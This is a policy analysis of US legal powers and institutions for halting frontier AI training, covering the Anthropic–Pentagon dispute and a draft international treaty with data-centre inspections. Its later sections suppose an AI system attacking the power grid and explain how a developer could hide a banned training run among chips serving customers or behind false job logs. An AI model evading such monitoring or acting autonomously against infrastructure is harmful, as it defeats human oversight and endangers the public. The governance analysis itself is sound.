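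The Commerce Department's rules on foreign technology are based on IEEPA and a 2019 order by Trump. They let the Commerce Secretary block transactions in information technology designed, made or supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of China, Russia or a few other countries. The department used them in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In a halt, it could use them to stop Chinese developers from selling to Americans who had lost access to domestic models. It could do little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

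### Networks and electricity

Section 606 of the Communications Act of 1934 is less useful than its wording suggests. In a war or national emergency, it lets the President close radio stations and any device that emits radiation between 10 kHz and 100 GHz and is "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". LawAI thinks this definition could arguably cover most servers, since computers emit radiation in that range. But Congress added the language in 1951 because it feared that enemy bombers could find American cities by homing in on transmissions, and servers would be of little use to bombers for that purpose.

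A separate clause lets the President close facilities for "wire communication", but only after he proclaims that there is a war or a threat of war. Even if a court accepted that this covers internet connections, he could only cut a data centre off from its users, and a training run inside could continue. Ball and Frazier dismiss both IEEPA and the Communications Act as grounds for compulsory model reviews, because courts would probably not accept such strained readings. Using either law to order a shutdown would require an even more strained reading.

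Emergency powers over electricity are more promising, at least for a few days. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order power plants to run and utilities to deliver power in an emergency. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has used it to keep old coal plants open, renewing the orders every 90 days. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department also used it to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres. Those orders helped maintain the electricity supply, and the data centres could keep computing.

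Section 215A of the Act suits an AI emergency better. If the President finds in writing that a cyberattack or physical attack threatens the grid, the Energy Secretary can give orders to the grid's owners, operators and users without notice or a hearing. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the President can allow renewals. If a model in a known data centre were attacking the grid, an order to cut the site's power would fit the law's purpose quite well, although a judge might have to decide whether a model acting on its own can commit a "malicious act".

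Officials could not plausibly use section 215A against a training run that did not threaten the grid. Cutting off utility power would also have little effect on a developer with its own gas turbines.

### The government as a customer

The Procurement Act lets a President set rules for federal contracts without an emergency, as long as the rules have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI calls this test lenient and thinks the President could require AI safety conditions in every AI-related contract. One such condition could forbid a contractor from releasing an advanced model before an approved review.

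A developer could avoid such a clause by giving up federal work. LawAI suggests closing this gap with a contract condition that bars contractors from doing business with AI companies that break the safety rules. It calls the idea novel and aggressive but expects it to hold up in court. That seems too confident. When Biden required federal contractors' employees to get COVID-19 vaccinations, three appeals courts kept his order on hold, though only for the parties or places in their cases. A ban on dealing with an AI company has less to do with efficient purchasing than a healthy workforce does.

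### The Anthropic designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested a harsher use of the government's purchasing power. After the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government issued four orders against it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found three of them unlawful in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August. A month later, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the fourth in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

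| Order | What it required | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency had to stop using Anthropic's products | Unlawful, according to Judge Lin |
| Hegseth's post, the same day | Military contractors had to end all commercial activity with Anthropic | Unlawful; the government concedes that no statute allowed it |
| Designation under section 3252 of Title 10 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Unlawful, according to Judge Lin |
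| Designation under section 4713 of Title 41 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, Anthropic received the two designations in separate letters on the same day. Both statutes deal with "supply chain risk" but define it differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, while Section 4713 covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

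Judge Lin held that section 3252 applies to covert acts, such as planting malicious code. She did not consider Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms remotely similar. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo, dated three days after the posts. In it, the government warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company can't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The day after the designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to punish the company for its public criticism.

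The D.C. Circuit's majority viewed Anthropic as a supplier the Pentagon couldn't rely on. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. A dispute over a military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

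Thayer (2026) similarly defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words describe different threats. The Pentagon surely has good reason not to buy a model that might refuse an order. But it could have stopped buying Claude, and "sabotage" is an odd word for terms that a supplier states openly before the customer signs.

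Neither ruling settles the matter. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The government had separately appealed Lin's earlier, temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief filed in Washington.

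The most relevant fact for a halt is that Anthropic kept training. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June while the section 4713 designation was in force. Hegseth's ban on all dealings between Anthropic and military contractors could have hurt the company much more, because cloud and chip companies also work for the military, but it is the only order the government no longer defends. Anthropic estimated that the orders together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

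The D.C. Circuit's reading could discourage caution. If restrictions inside a model can make its developer a supply-chain risk, a company that builds in strong safeguards may lose military business to one that doesn't. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

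### Presidential power without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He relied on his general powers as President and commander-in-chief. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* 55 days later.

Judges now mostly use Justice Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done:

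- With Congress's authorisation, the President's power is at its greatest.
- Where Congress has been silent, his power is uncertain and depends on the circumstances.
- Against Congress's will, he has only the powers that the Constitution gives to him alone.

Seizing a data centre would probably belong in the last group, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power lapse in 1953. An order to stop training is harder to classify. The government would argue that Congress has been silent, since it has passed no law on the subject. Developers would reply that Congress has passed several detailed emergency laws, none of which allows such an order. Truman's lawyers also argued from emergency and congressional silence, and they lost even though the country was at war.

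*Youngstown* is less useful to a company when the President only gives orders to his own agencies. Anthropic argued that Trump had no power to make all federal agencies stop using its products. Lin rejected this argument, though she ruled for the company on other grounds. She also noted that a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. If a halt order cited a statute, developers would therefore do better to sue the agency enforcing it and argue about the statute's wording.

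### Major questions

Those words would have to be clear, because under the major questions doctrine the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak plainly if an old or general law is to allow a decision of vast economic and political significance. In 2021 the Court blocked a ban on evictions, even though the ban was temporary and the pandemic was a real emergency, because the law behind it mentioned much narrower measures, such as fumigation and pest control.

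The major questions doctrine covers decisions like a halt across the AI industry, but it is unclear whether it applies with full force when a President acts on national security. Chief Justice Roberts applied it to Trump's tariffs, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Three other justices reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation, and Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine doesn't belong in foreign affairs. The government might therefore win some votes by presenting a halt as a defence against foreign threats, though this would be harder if the danger came from a US laboratory.

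### Free speech

Developers would also argue that a halt restricts speech. In the 1990s, courts treated source code as protected expression and so struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks the speech argument is weaker for model weights, because they control what a computer does and no human can read them.

Whether a model's answers are speech is legally unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Whether or not the output is speech, users have a right to receive information, and developers make choices about how their models answer. A ban on releasing or using a model therefore raises a more serious speech problem than a ban on training one.

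A court's ruling on a halt would depend heavily on the government's reason for imposing it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, although some 170 million Americans used it. The Court accepted that Congress was worried about China collecting users' data, not about the opinions in the videos. A limit of 10^27 operations on training also has nothing to do with opinions. But if the President announced the limit in a post attacking "woke" AI, the developers' lawyers would cite the post as evidence that he was targeting opinions, as Anthropic's lawyers could with Trump's post.

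### Due process

The Constitution also entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something it has a right to, except in urgent cases. Lin found no urgency in Anthropic's case, since the company could not tamper with models already in use and the Pentagon decided when to deploy new ones. An agency could more easily justify acting without notice if a model was already attacking hospitals, as long as it showed the company the evidence and gave it a hearing soon afterwards.

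Courts don't always cancel an order because the government followed bad procedure. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had denied due process to Hesai, which it had listed as a Chinese military company. As Lin recounts, the court sent the listing back to the Pentagon for reconsideration without cancelling it. A halt with the same defect might stay in force while officials held the hearing they had skipped, but a halt that lacked a legal basis would be far less likely to survive.

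### Three kinds of order

| Order | Best available basis | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| One model, for days or weeks | Export controls; a grid emergency if the model is attacking the grid | Fair |
| All developers, for months | Defense Production Act allocation during a real chip shortage, with an IEEPA ban on chip imports | Weak |
| A permanent ban | None | Almost none |

A short order against one model helps the government because it may end before a judge can rule. Anthropic got its first injunction 27 days after Trump's post, while the June controls on its models lasted only 18 days. If a judge does rule, the government should have a decent chance if it can show that the model is dangerous and that the government would treat a competitor's model the same way. Its case is weaker if it also wants to stop training or internal use, because the export rules mostly cover foreigners' access.

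An order against all developers would probably face a lawsuit within days. The government could cite the wartime ruling on gold mines to oppose compensation claims, but it would still need a statute that allows the order. The closest is the allocation power, which depends on a shortage. A judge could suspend the order within weeks, and the steel case shows that the Supreme Court can rule in under two months. An order that lasted two months would still have some value, because developers who obeyed it could not start and finish a 29-day training run in that time. A President might knowingly issue a legally weak order to gain that time while Congress debated a bill.

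A permanent ban by presidential order would fail for nearly every reason above. Emergency declarations lapse after a year unless the President renews them, and a permanent danger is hard to describe as an emergency. Even if the courts allowed the ban, the next President could revoke it on their first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

### What a short statute would have to contain

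Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein argued that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set meaningful standards and a defined process. For a halt, a fairly short statute could cure most of the weaknesses:

1. It should expressly allow the government to prohibit training, internal use and release above a stated level. This would answer *Youngstown* and the major questions doctrine.
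2. A named official should have to find, in writing and before the order, that models above that level pose one of several listed dangers. Loss of control should be on the list, so that nobody has to disguise it as a chip shortage.
3. The level should depend on compute or tested abilities and apply to every developer. This would make claims of censorship and favouritism much harder to prove.
4. The order should be able to take effect at once, with the evidence and a hearing to follow within about two weeks. A single appeals court should hear all challenges. Section 4713 already works roughly like this, since it allows officials to delay notice in urgent cases and sends companies to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.
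5. The statute should say how long an order lasts and who can extend it. Letting orders continue until Congress votes to stop them would avoid the Defense Production Act's renewal problem, but might cost the bill some support.

Developers would still bring free-speech claims, and the TikTok ruling suggests the government would have a good chance of defeating them. The TikTok law also shows how fast Congress can act, since the House bill became law in April 2024, 50 days after its introduction. But when the ban took effect the following January, Trump declined to enforce it and kept extending the deadline for about a year, until TikTok's owner completed a deal.

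## Carrying out an international agreement

A halt enacted by Congress would still bind only companies under American jurisdiction, and most advocates of a halt think such a limited one would gain very little time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Both figures are rough, and nobody knows how far today's most advanced AI is from superintelligence.

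A paper from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) includes a full draft treaty. Not every country would have to join. MIRI argues that a coalition could detect and deter outsiders if it controlled advanced chips, fabs and cloud computing. That seems plausible for now, because one Dutch company makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. It will become less plausible as China builds its own supply chain.

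TSMC is in Taiwan, which China would not accept as a party to a treaty between states. The draft suggests copying the three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites.

### What the draft would require

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
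| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, including code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

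The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule and about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because the compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after one year a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 without exceeding the limit. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

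The 16-chip rule fits the training limits because a small undeclared cluster would take years to reach the banned level. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, which requires approval, and two years to perform 10^24, which is banned.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could expand later and could act only by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and keep a list of approved training methods. Either country could veto its decisions. It could order a pause in a training run that looked dangerous, and in urgent cases its director could change a threshold immediately, for up to 30 days.

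Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the United States would have to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and make sure it was in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a large data centre and use them remotely. The government would have to submit a register listing the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and how they are connected. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. It would also have to accept continuous inspection, help monitor chip factories, and refuse chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty.

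### An inspection at a chemical plant

BIS already hosts and escorts international inspectors at American factories, according to its *Lessons learned from industry inspections*. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires companies that handle certain toxic chemicals to file annual declarations and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

The convention also covers plants that make more than 200 metric tons a year of many ordinary organic chemicals, because some of them could switch to making weapons. At such a plant, a routine inspection goes roughly like this:

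1. The company declares its production to BIS, and the US government passes the information to the OPCW.
2. The OPCW selects the plant and tells the US government at least 120 hours before its team arrives.
3. BIS notifies the plant and offers help with preparation. If the owner refuses entry, BIS seeks an administrative warrant.
4. A Commerce-led "host team" accompanies the inspectors to the site. The inspection officially begins with a briefing that the Bureau of Industry and Security expects the plant to write and present itself.
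5. The inspectors have up to 24 hours to tour the plant and check its records against the declaration. The host team negotiates what they may see, so that the company can protect its trade secrets.
6. The inspectors review their preliminary findings with the host team and the plant within a day of finishing, and send a report later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008) says that the first 100 inspections caused no reported loss of confidential business information. BIS had reason to advertise this, but chemical companies would surely have complained to Congress if inspectors had been leaking it. The 100 inspections took almost nine years from the publication of the first rules, so BIS hosted fewer than one a month on average.

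BIS has a similar job under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information about civilian nuclear work and more access to it. For example, BIS collects declarations from companies that make certain nuclear equipment and escorts IAEA inspectors who visit them.

The chemical treaty also allows challenge inspections, in which one country accuses another of cheating and asks for a visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rules extend these to private sites that never had to declare anything. The draft treaty on AI would rely on challenge inspections to find secret clusters, but the OPCW has never carried one out, so the procedure is untested against a country that is hiding something.

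American law also lets the President refuse any chemical inspection that might threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress gave the President the same power to refuse AI inspections, China would want that right too. Each side could then keep inspectors out of its military data centres, which would be the obvious places to hide a forbidden training run.

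### From a chemical plant to a data centre

Much of the existing inspection procedure would carry over to an AI agreement. BIS staff know how to collect confidential declarations, notify a site, request a warrant and keep inspectors out of areas the inspection doesn't cover. A company that had never dealt with foreign inspectors would benefit from their experience.

The timing would not carry over. In the earlier example of a reportable training run, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performed 4 × 10^19 operations per second. At that speed:

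- 10^22 operations take 250 seconds, or about four minutes
- 10^24 operations take 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours

The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. A cluster could exceed the limit and finish the run before they arrived. Occasional visits with several days' notice would be almost useless at the largest sites, so those sites need cameras, meters and resident inspectors.

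Keeping resident inspectors at every declared site would take far more people than BIS has. Covering one post around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. If consolidation left 200 declared sites in the United States, with two people on duty at each, the government would need 200 × 2 × 5 = 2,000 people. The number of sites is a guess, but even 30 sites would take about as many people as BIS's whole enforcement unit of 299.

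Equipment can reduce that burden, as it does for nuclear inspectors. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Cameras and seals would work equally well on a chip rack for showing that nobody had added chips or changed the cables, but they could not show what program was running.

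The draft lists several ways to monitor and limit how an operator uses its chips. The operator could declare every job its chips had done, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether they got the same results. Power and network readings would help inspectors notice undeclared work. They could also require slow connections between groups of chips, which would hinder training more than inference because a finished model can answer users' questions on a much smaller group.

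The cable method is less effective against reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from those that score well. Most of the computing goes into producing the answers, which is inference. Developers could probably do a good deal of this training over slow connections, so inspectors would need the other methods as well.

AI inspectors would see more valuable secrets than inspectors at a chemical plant do. The draft agreement would give the Coalition Technical Body access to the code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP. It forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data, but an experienced engineer could remember a training method after reading it once. American and Chinese developers would both worry about this, and the inspectors who understood the code best would be the most likely to learn something from it.

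A company could break the deemed-export rule by showing a visiting Chinese inspector controlled chip technology without a licence, though BIS could write an exception quickly.

Running existing models would be harder to police than training new ones. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could mostly ignore inference because existing models did not seem clearly capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. That assumption is harder to defend now that developers use AI for a growing share of their own research. Inspectors would have to check whether a thousand copies of a model were helping customers or improving training algorithms. They might have to read users' conversations to find out, and users would object.

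As a fallback, the draft requires owners to switch off any cluster whose activity inspectors can't verify. An electricity meter and a person at the site can confirm the shutdown without new technology. But a cluster switched off because the monitoring isn't ready can't run the existing models that the treaty is meant to leave available.

### Laboratories, spies and foreign partners

The Energy Department's national laboratories probably have the most useful technical skills for this work. Los Alamos has trained IAEA inspectors for decades, and Sandia has designed cameras and seals that reveal tampering. Several laboratories also run very large supercomputers, so their staff can recognise a large computing job from its power and network use. Few other organisations have both kinds of expertise.

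These skills are strong, but the laboratories are busy with other work. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which has them work with AI companies to speed up scientific research. The laboratories would have a conflict of interest in enforcing a halt, because they would be helping to restrict systems that their own scientists wanted to use.

The United States is losing its experience of inspecting a rival. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year, but the visits stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026. The Pentagon agency that ran the inspections still exists, but each year fewer of its staff have experience negotiating access to missiles with Russian officers.

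Intelligence agencies could help check that a country's register was complete. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The agencies would therefore be most useful against a secret project big enough to compete at the frontier. The draft allows the United States and China to do their own spying, so the CIA wouldn't have to show Beijing how it had found a site.

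The agencies' collection systems appear to be intact, but the office that coordinates them announced in August 2025 that it would cut its staff by more than 40%. Its director, Jay Clayton, now also runs Trump's Super Intelligence Force. In a halt, the same official would be responsible for catching secret AI projects and coordinating the government's own use of AI.

CAISI's foreign contacts could help confirm American test results. In November 2024 its predecessor hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members compare ways of testing models. If Britain and Japan could reproduce an American finding that a model was dangerous, other governments would have more reason to believe it. But the network doesn't inspect data centres, and China was not among its founding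 members. CAISI also has too few people to lend many to an international agency.

### Washington's position on international commitments

The administration opposes the kind of body that the draft would create. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). CAISSI has a duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation, so it would need new instructions before it could help an international agency stop an American training run.

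The United States also did not sign the Paris Call, a declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron promoted in November 2026, and neither did China. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Four of the companies have headquarters in the United States: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

The declaration asks little of governments, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained about its lack of enforcement power. One of its promises would still be useful in a halt. Developers commit to build ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", and the June order against Anthropic did not cover those activities. Having an off switch doesn't settle when to use it, but an official would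 enforce a halt more easily at a company that had already built and tested one.

The signatories also plan to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository. CAISSI could read these even if the United States had not signed, but it would then have less say in what the other countries measured.

Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing directly. In September the two countries created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to open a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes'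 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he insisted that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. Unlike the military agreement, a halt would interfere with that lead, and Scher and colleagues list giving it up among the drawbacks of their plan.

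The talks could still help a later treaty. Scher and colleagues expect governments to start with transparency and confidence-building, as they often have in arms control. An incident channel is a reasonable first step. Officials who had exchanged a few accurate warnings would find it easier to discuss inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What could start within months

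The two treaties that BIS helps to carry out took years to reach American companies:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| United States signed | January 1993 | June 1998 |
| Senate gave consent | April 1997 | March 2004 |
| Congress passed an implementing law | October 1998 | December 2006 |
| BIS published rules for industry | December 1999 | October 2008 |

The draft's 120 days look very optimistic beside delays of almost seven years and more than ten. But most of that delay came from politicians who were in no hurry. If a disaster had frightened both parties, Congress could approve an agreement and change domestic law in a single statute, which would need a majority in each house instead of two-thirds of the Senate. Officials would still have to write rules and hire people, and BIS's rules for the chemical treaty took 32 months after the Senate approved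 it.

A President could begin some of the work before Congress acted:

| Duty | Earliest realistic start | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse chips to countries outside the treaty | Days | Little, since BIS can change its licensing rules at once |
| Declare the largest clusters | About six weeks | Little, if Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force |
| Declare every cluster above 16 H100s | Several months to a year | A list of owners and people to check it |
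| Admit foreign inspectors to sites whose owners agree | A few months | An export exception, trained escorts and rules on secrets |
| Admit inspectors against an owner's wishes | After a new law | A warrant procedure for data centres |
| Ban training above 10^24 FLOP for years | After a new law | A clear legal power over domestic training |
| Restrict AI research | After a new law, if courts allow it | A definition that survives a free-speech challenge |
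| Monitor chips remotely | Two to five years | Hardware that a hostile government can't easily fool |

The register would be slow to compile because the limit is only 16 H100s. The largest developers and cloud companies could report most of the country's computing power in one survey, but 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many universities, hospitals and start-ups can afford. BIS would have to trace these smaller buyers through sales records. Scher and colleagues mention a staged alternative, in which governments declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. The United States could probably come close to that schedule, because there are few such sites and outsiders already know where many of them are.

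The two-to-five-year estimate for remote monitoring comes from a 2024 study, and Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress when they repeated it in 2025. They think engineers could fit existing chips with the necessary equipment in one or two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Until then, countries would depend on on-site inspectors.

A new law would have to go further than the chemical weapons law. OPCW inspectors report their findings, and the US government decides how to respond. Under the draft, an international agency could order an American company to pause a training run, and a Chinese inspector could refuse to approve one at an American university. Developers would argue in court that Congress can't give foreigners such power. Congress could reduce that risk by having a US official issue every order after hearing from the agency. This would add little delay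 if the official had to act within hours, but China would want to know what would happen if the official refused.

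## How much a future halt would depend on these institutions

Suppose that in early December 2026 an AI system shuts down parts of the American power grid. On Monday 7 December the President orders a 90-day halt to all training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold California's law already uses. Congress has passed nothing new, so he relies on the Defense Production Act's power to allocate scarce goods. His order requires developers to move chips from training to finding flaws in utilities' software, but allows data centres to keep serving customers.

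### Ninety days with the powers of December 2026

| Time | Who acts | Data they need | Work that belongs to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (7 December) | The President and the Commerce Department | Evidence of a chip shortage; names of companies above the limit | Keeping a current list of large training runs |
| Week 1 | Congress, Commerce and the Justice Department | Computer logs, power readings and customer bills from data centres | Checking that a site has stopped training while it still serves users |
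| Month 1 (to early January) | Federal courts and BIS | Companies' survey answers; evidence of the danger; reports on chips sent abroad | Checking what American companies run on their chips abroad |
| Day 90 (6 March) | The President, with advice from the NSA and CAISSI | Tests of whether the danger has fallen | Deciding what would make it safe to restart |

On day 1, the President signs his findings about the shortage, and Commerce sends the order to the 15 or so companies that might be above the limit. The department's 2024 survey is badly out of date, but officials know who the large developers are, and the order can bind anyone above the limit even if they weren't sent it. BIS could also take the model that caused the blackout offline that evening, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, but doing so would not affect training.

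The order has to cover training runs already under way. The simplest rule would count all the computation a run has already used toward the limit, so a developer at 8 × 10^25 operations would have 2 × 10^25 left. The developer could then save the partly trained weights and resume training in March. Because stopping wouldn't destroy any work, companies should be more willing to comply than a factory owner whose furnaces would crack if they cooled.

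Complying would still be expensive, since 100,000 H100s cost $432 million over 90 days at $2 an hour per chip. No developer would leave them idle when it could use them for defensive work or paying customers, so nearly every large data centre would keep running.

The Defense Production Act's main powers expire on Friday 11 December, the fifth day of the halt. Congress would probably renew them in time, having just lived through a blackout. If it didn't, the order would lapse.

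### Has the data centre stopped training?

A site that keeps serving users is much harder to check than one that is switched off, because the same chips can also do the work that a halt would prohibit. Barnett and colleagues list classifying a site's work from outside measurements as one option, but they refer to an earlier study for the method.

At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. An inspector looking for a forbidden run of 10^26 operations would therefore be looking for about 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21), or 32,000, chips working together for the whole period. A developer with 100,000 chips at one site could hide them among 68,000 others that really were serving customers.

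The inspector could start by comparing the number of chips switched on with the amount of text the site produced and what customers paid for it. If the customers' requests would keep only 60,000 chips busy, the company has to explain the other 40,000. The estimate can be rough, since an error of 10,000 chips would be too small to hide the run.

But the company might have an innocent explanation, such as keeping spare chips for busy hours or using them for internal work that looks like serving customers. The inspector would then need the job logs, which record what program ran on which chip, and would have to know enough about training to notice a false log.

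The authority and expertise needed to check compliance with a halt are spread across the government. Commerce can inspect records and premises while the Defense Production Act is in force. Engineers at the national laboratories can read a job log, and CAISI's evaluators know how developers build models. No office brings these people together, and nobody has practised the check.

Weekly site visits would not take a huge staff. If 30 sites were large enough to matter, and a team of three could visit two sites a week, 45 people could visit every site weekly. IFP describes ways to find such people quickly, including borrowing staff from other agencies without reimbursement. IFP considers these stopgaps too small to support even a limited version of CAISSI, but they could probably supply 45 engineers for three months.

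Weekly visits would be frequent enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, because it could complete only about a quarter of a forbidden run between visits. Much faster clusters would still need resident inspectors.

### From the first month to day 90

By early January most companies should have answered Commerce's questions, and a judge may have ruled on whether the chip shortage was a pretext.

Some companies would also try to train models at their own data centres abroad. BIS could quickly tighten its rules on the chips in those centres, but it would have few officials abroad to check compliance.

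On 6 March the President has to renew the order or let it lapse. The NSA could tell him whether utilities had fixed the flaws that the attack exploited. Nobody in the government is responsible for deciding what would make the next generation of models safe to train, so he would probably decide based on cost and public opinion. If he let the order lapse, developers with saved weights could restart the next morning. The order would have delayed their largest runs by about three months, but researchers could have spent that time on the smaller experiments it allowed, so the delay to AI progress would be shorter.

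### The wage and price freeze of 1971

The federal government has imposed a 90-day freeze before. On 15 August 1971 President Nixon froze prices, rents and wages across most of the economy to slow inflation.

In 1970, Congress gave Nixon the power to control prices, against his wishes, in a bill that also extended the Defense Production Act. In *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act*, Nixon (1970) called price controls a last resort for an emergency such as all-out war and said he would have withheld his approval if the Act had not been about to expire. He also told Congress that if it wanted controls, it should make them mandatory, which the House had just refused to do by 270 votes to 11.

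A Congress that wanted a halt could use the same method now. The Defense Production Act needs another renewal, and members could use the renewal bill to give the President the power to stop AI training. A President who disliked that power might still sign the bill to keep the rest of the Act, and he or a successor could use the power later.

The White House's *Executive Order 11615* (1971) froze prices at once. Nobody could charge more than the highest price they had commonly charged in the previous 30 days. A new Cost of Living Council could demand records and use the staff of any other agency. Wilful violators faced fines of up to $5,000.

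The Council had only a few dozen staff, according to Financial History (2021), so it gave the daily work to the Office of Emergency Preparedness (OEP), an agency of about 300 people that usually dealt with hurricanes and earthquakes. Time reported that the OEP's director was on his ranch near Denver when the White House called. He telephoned his eight regional directors and set them to work.

Officials had done almost no planning, because a leak would have led businesses to raise prices before the freeze. A halt has the same problem, because developers who learned of it a month in advance, through a leak or an early announcement, could bring forward their largest training runs.

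OEP relied on staff and offices borrowed from other agencies. Financial History puts its own staff at 560 by the end, with another 485 people on loan from more than two dozen agencies. Some 2,500 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) employees worked on the freeze at least part time, and the public could ask questions at 360 IRS offices and 2,019 farm-service offices. By comparison, the wartime price office had 63,000 paid staff and over 200,000 volunteers at its peak, according to Time's *Nixon's Grand Design for Recovery*.

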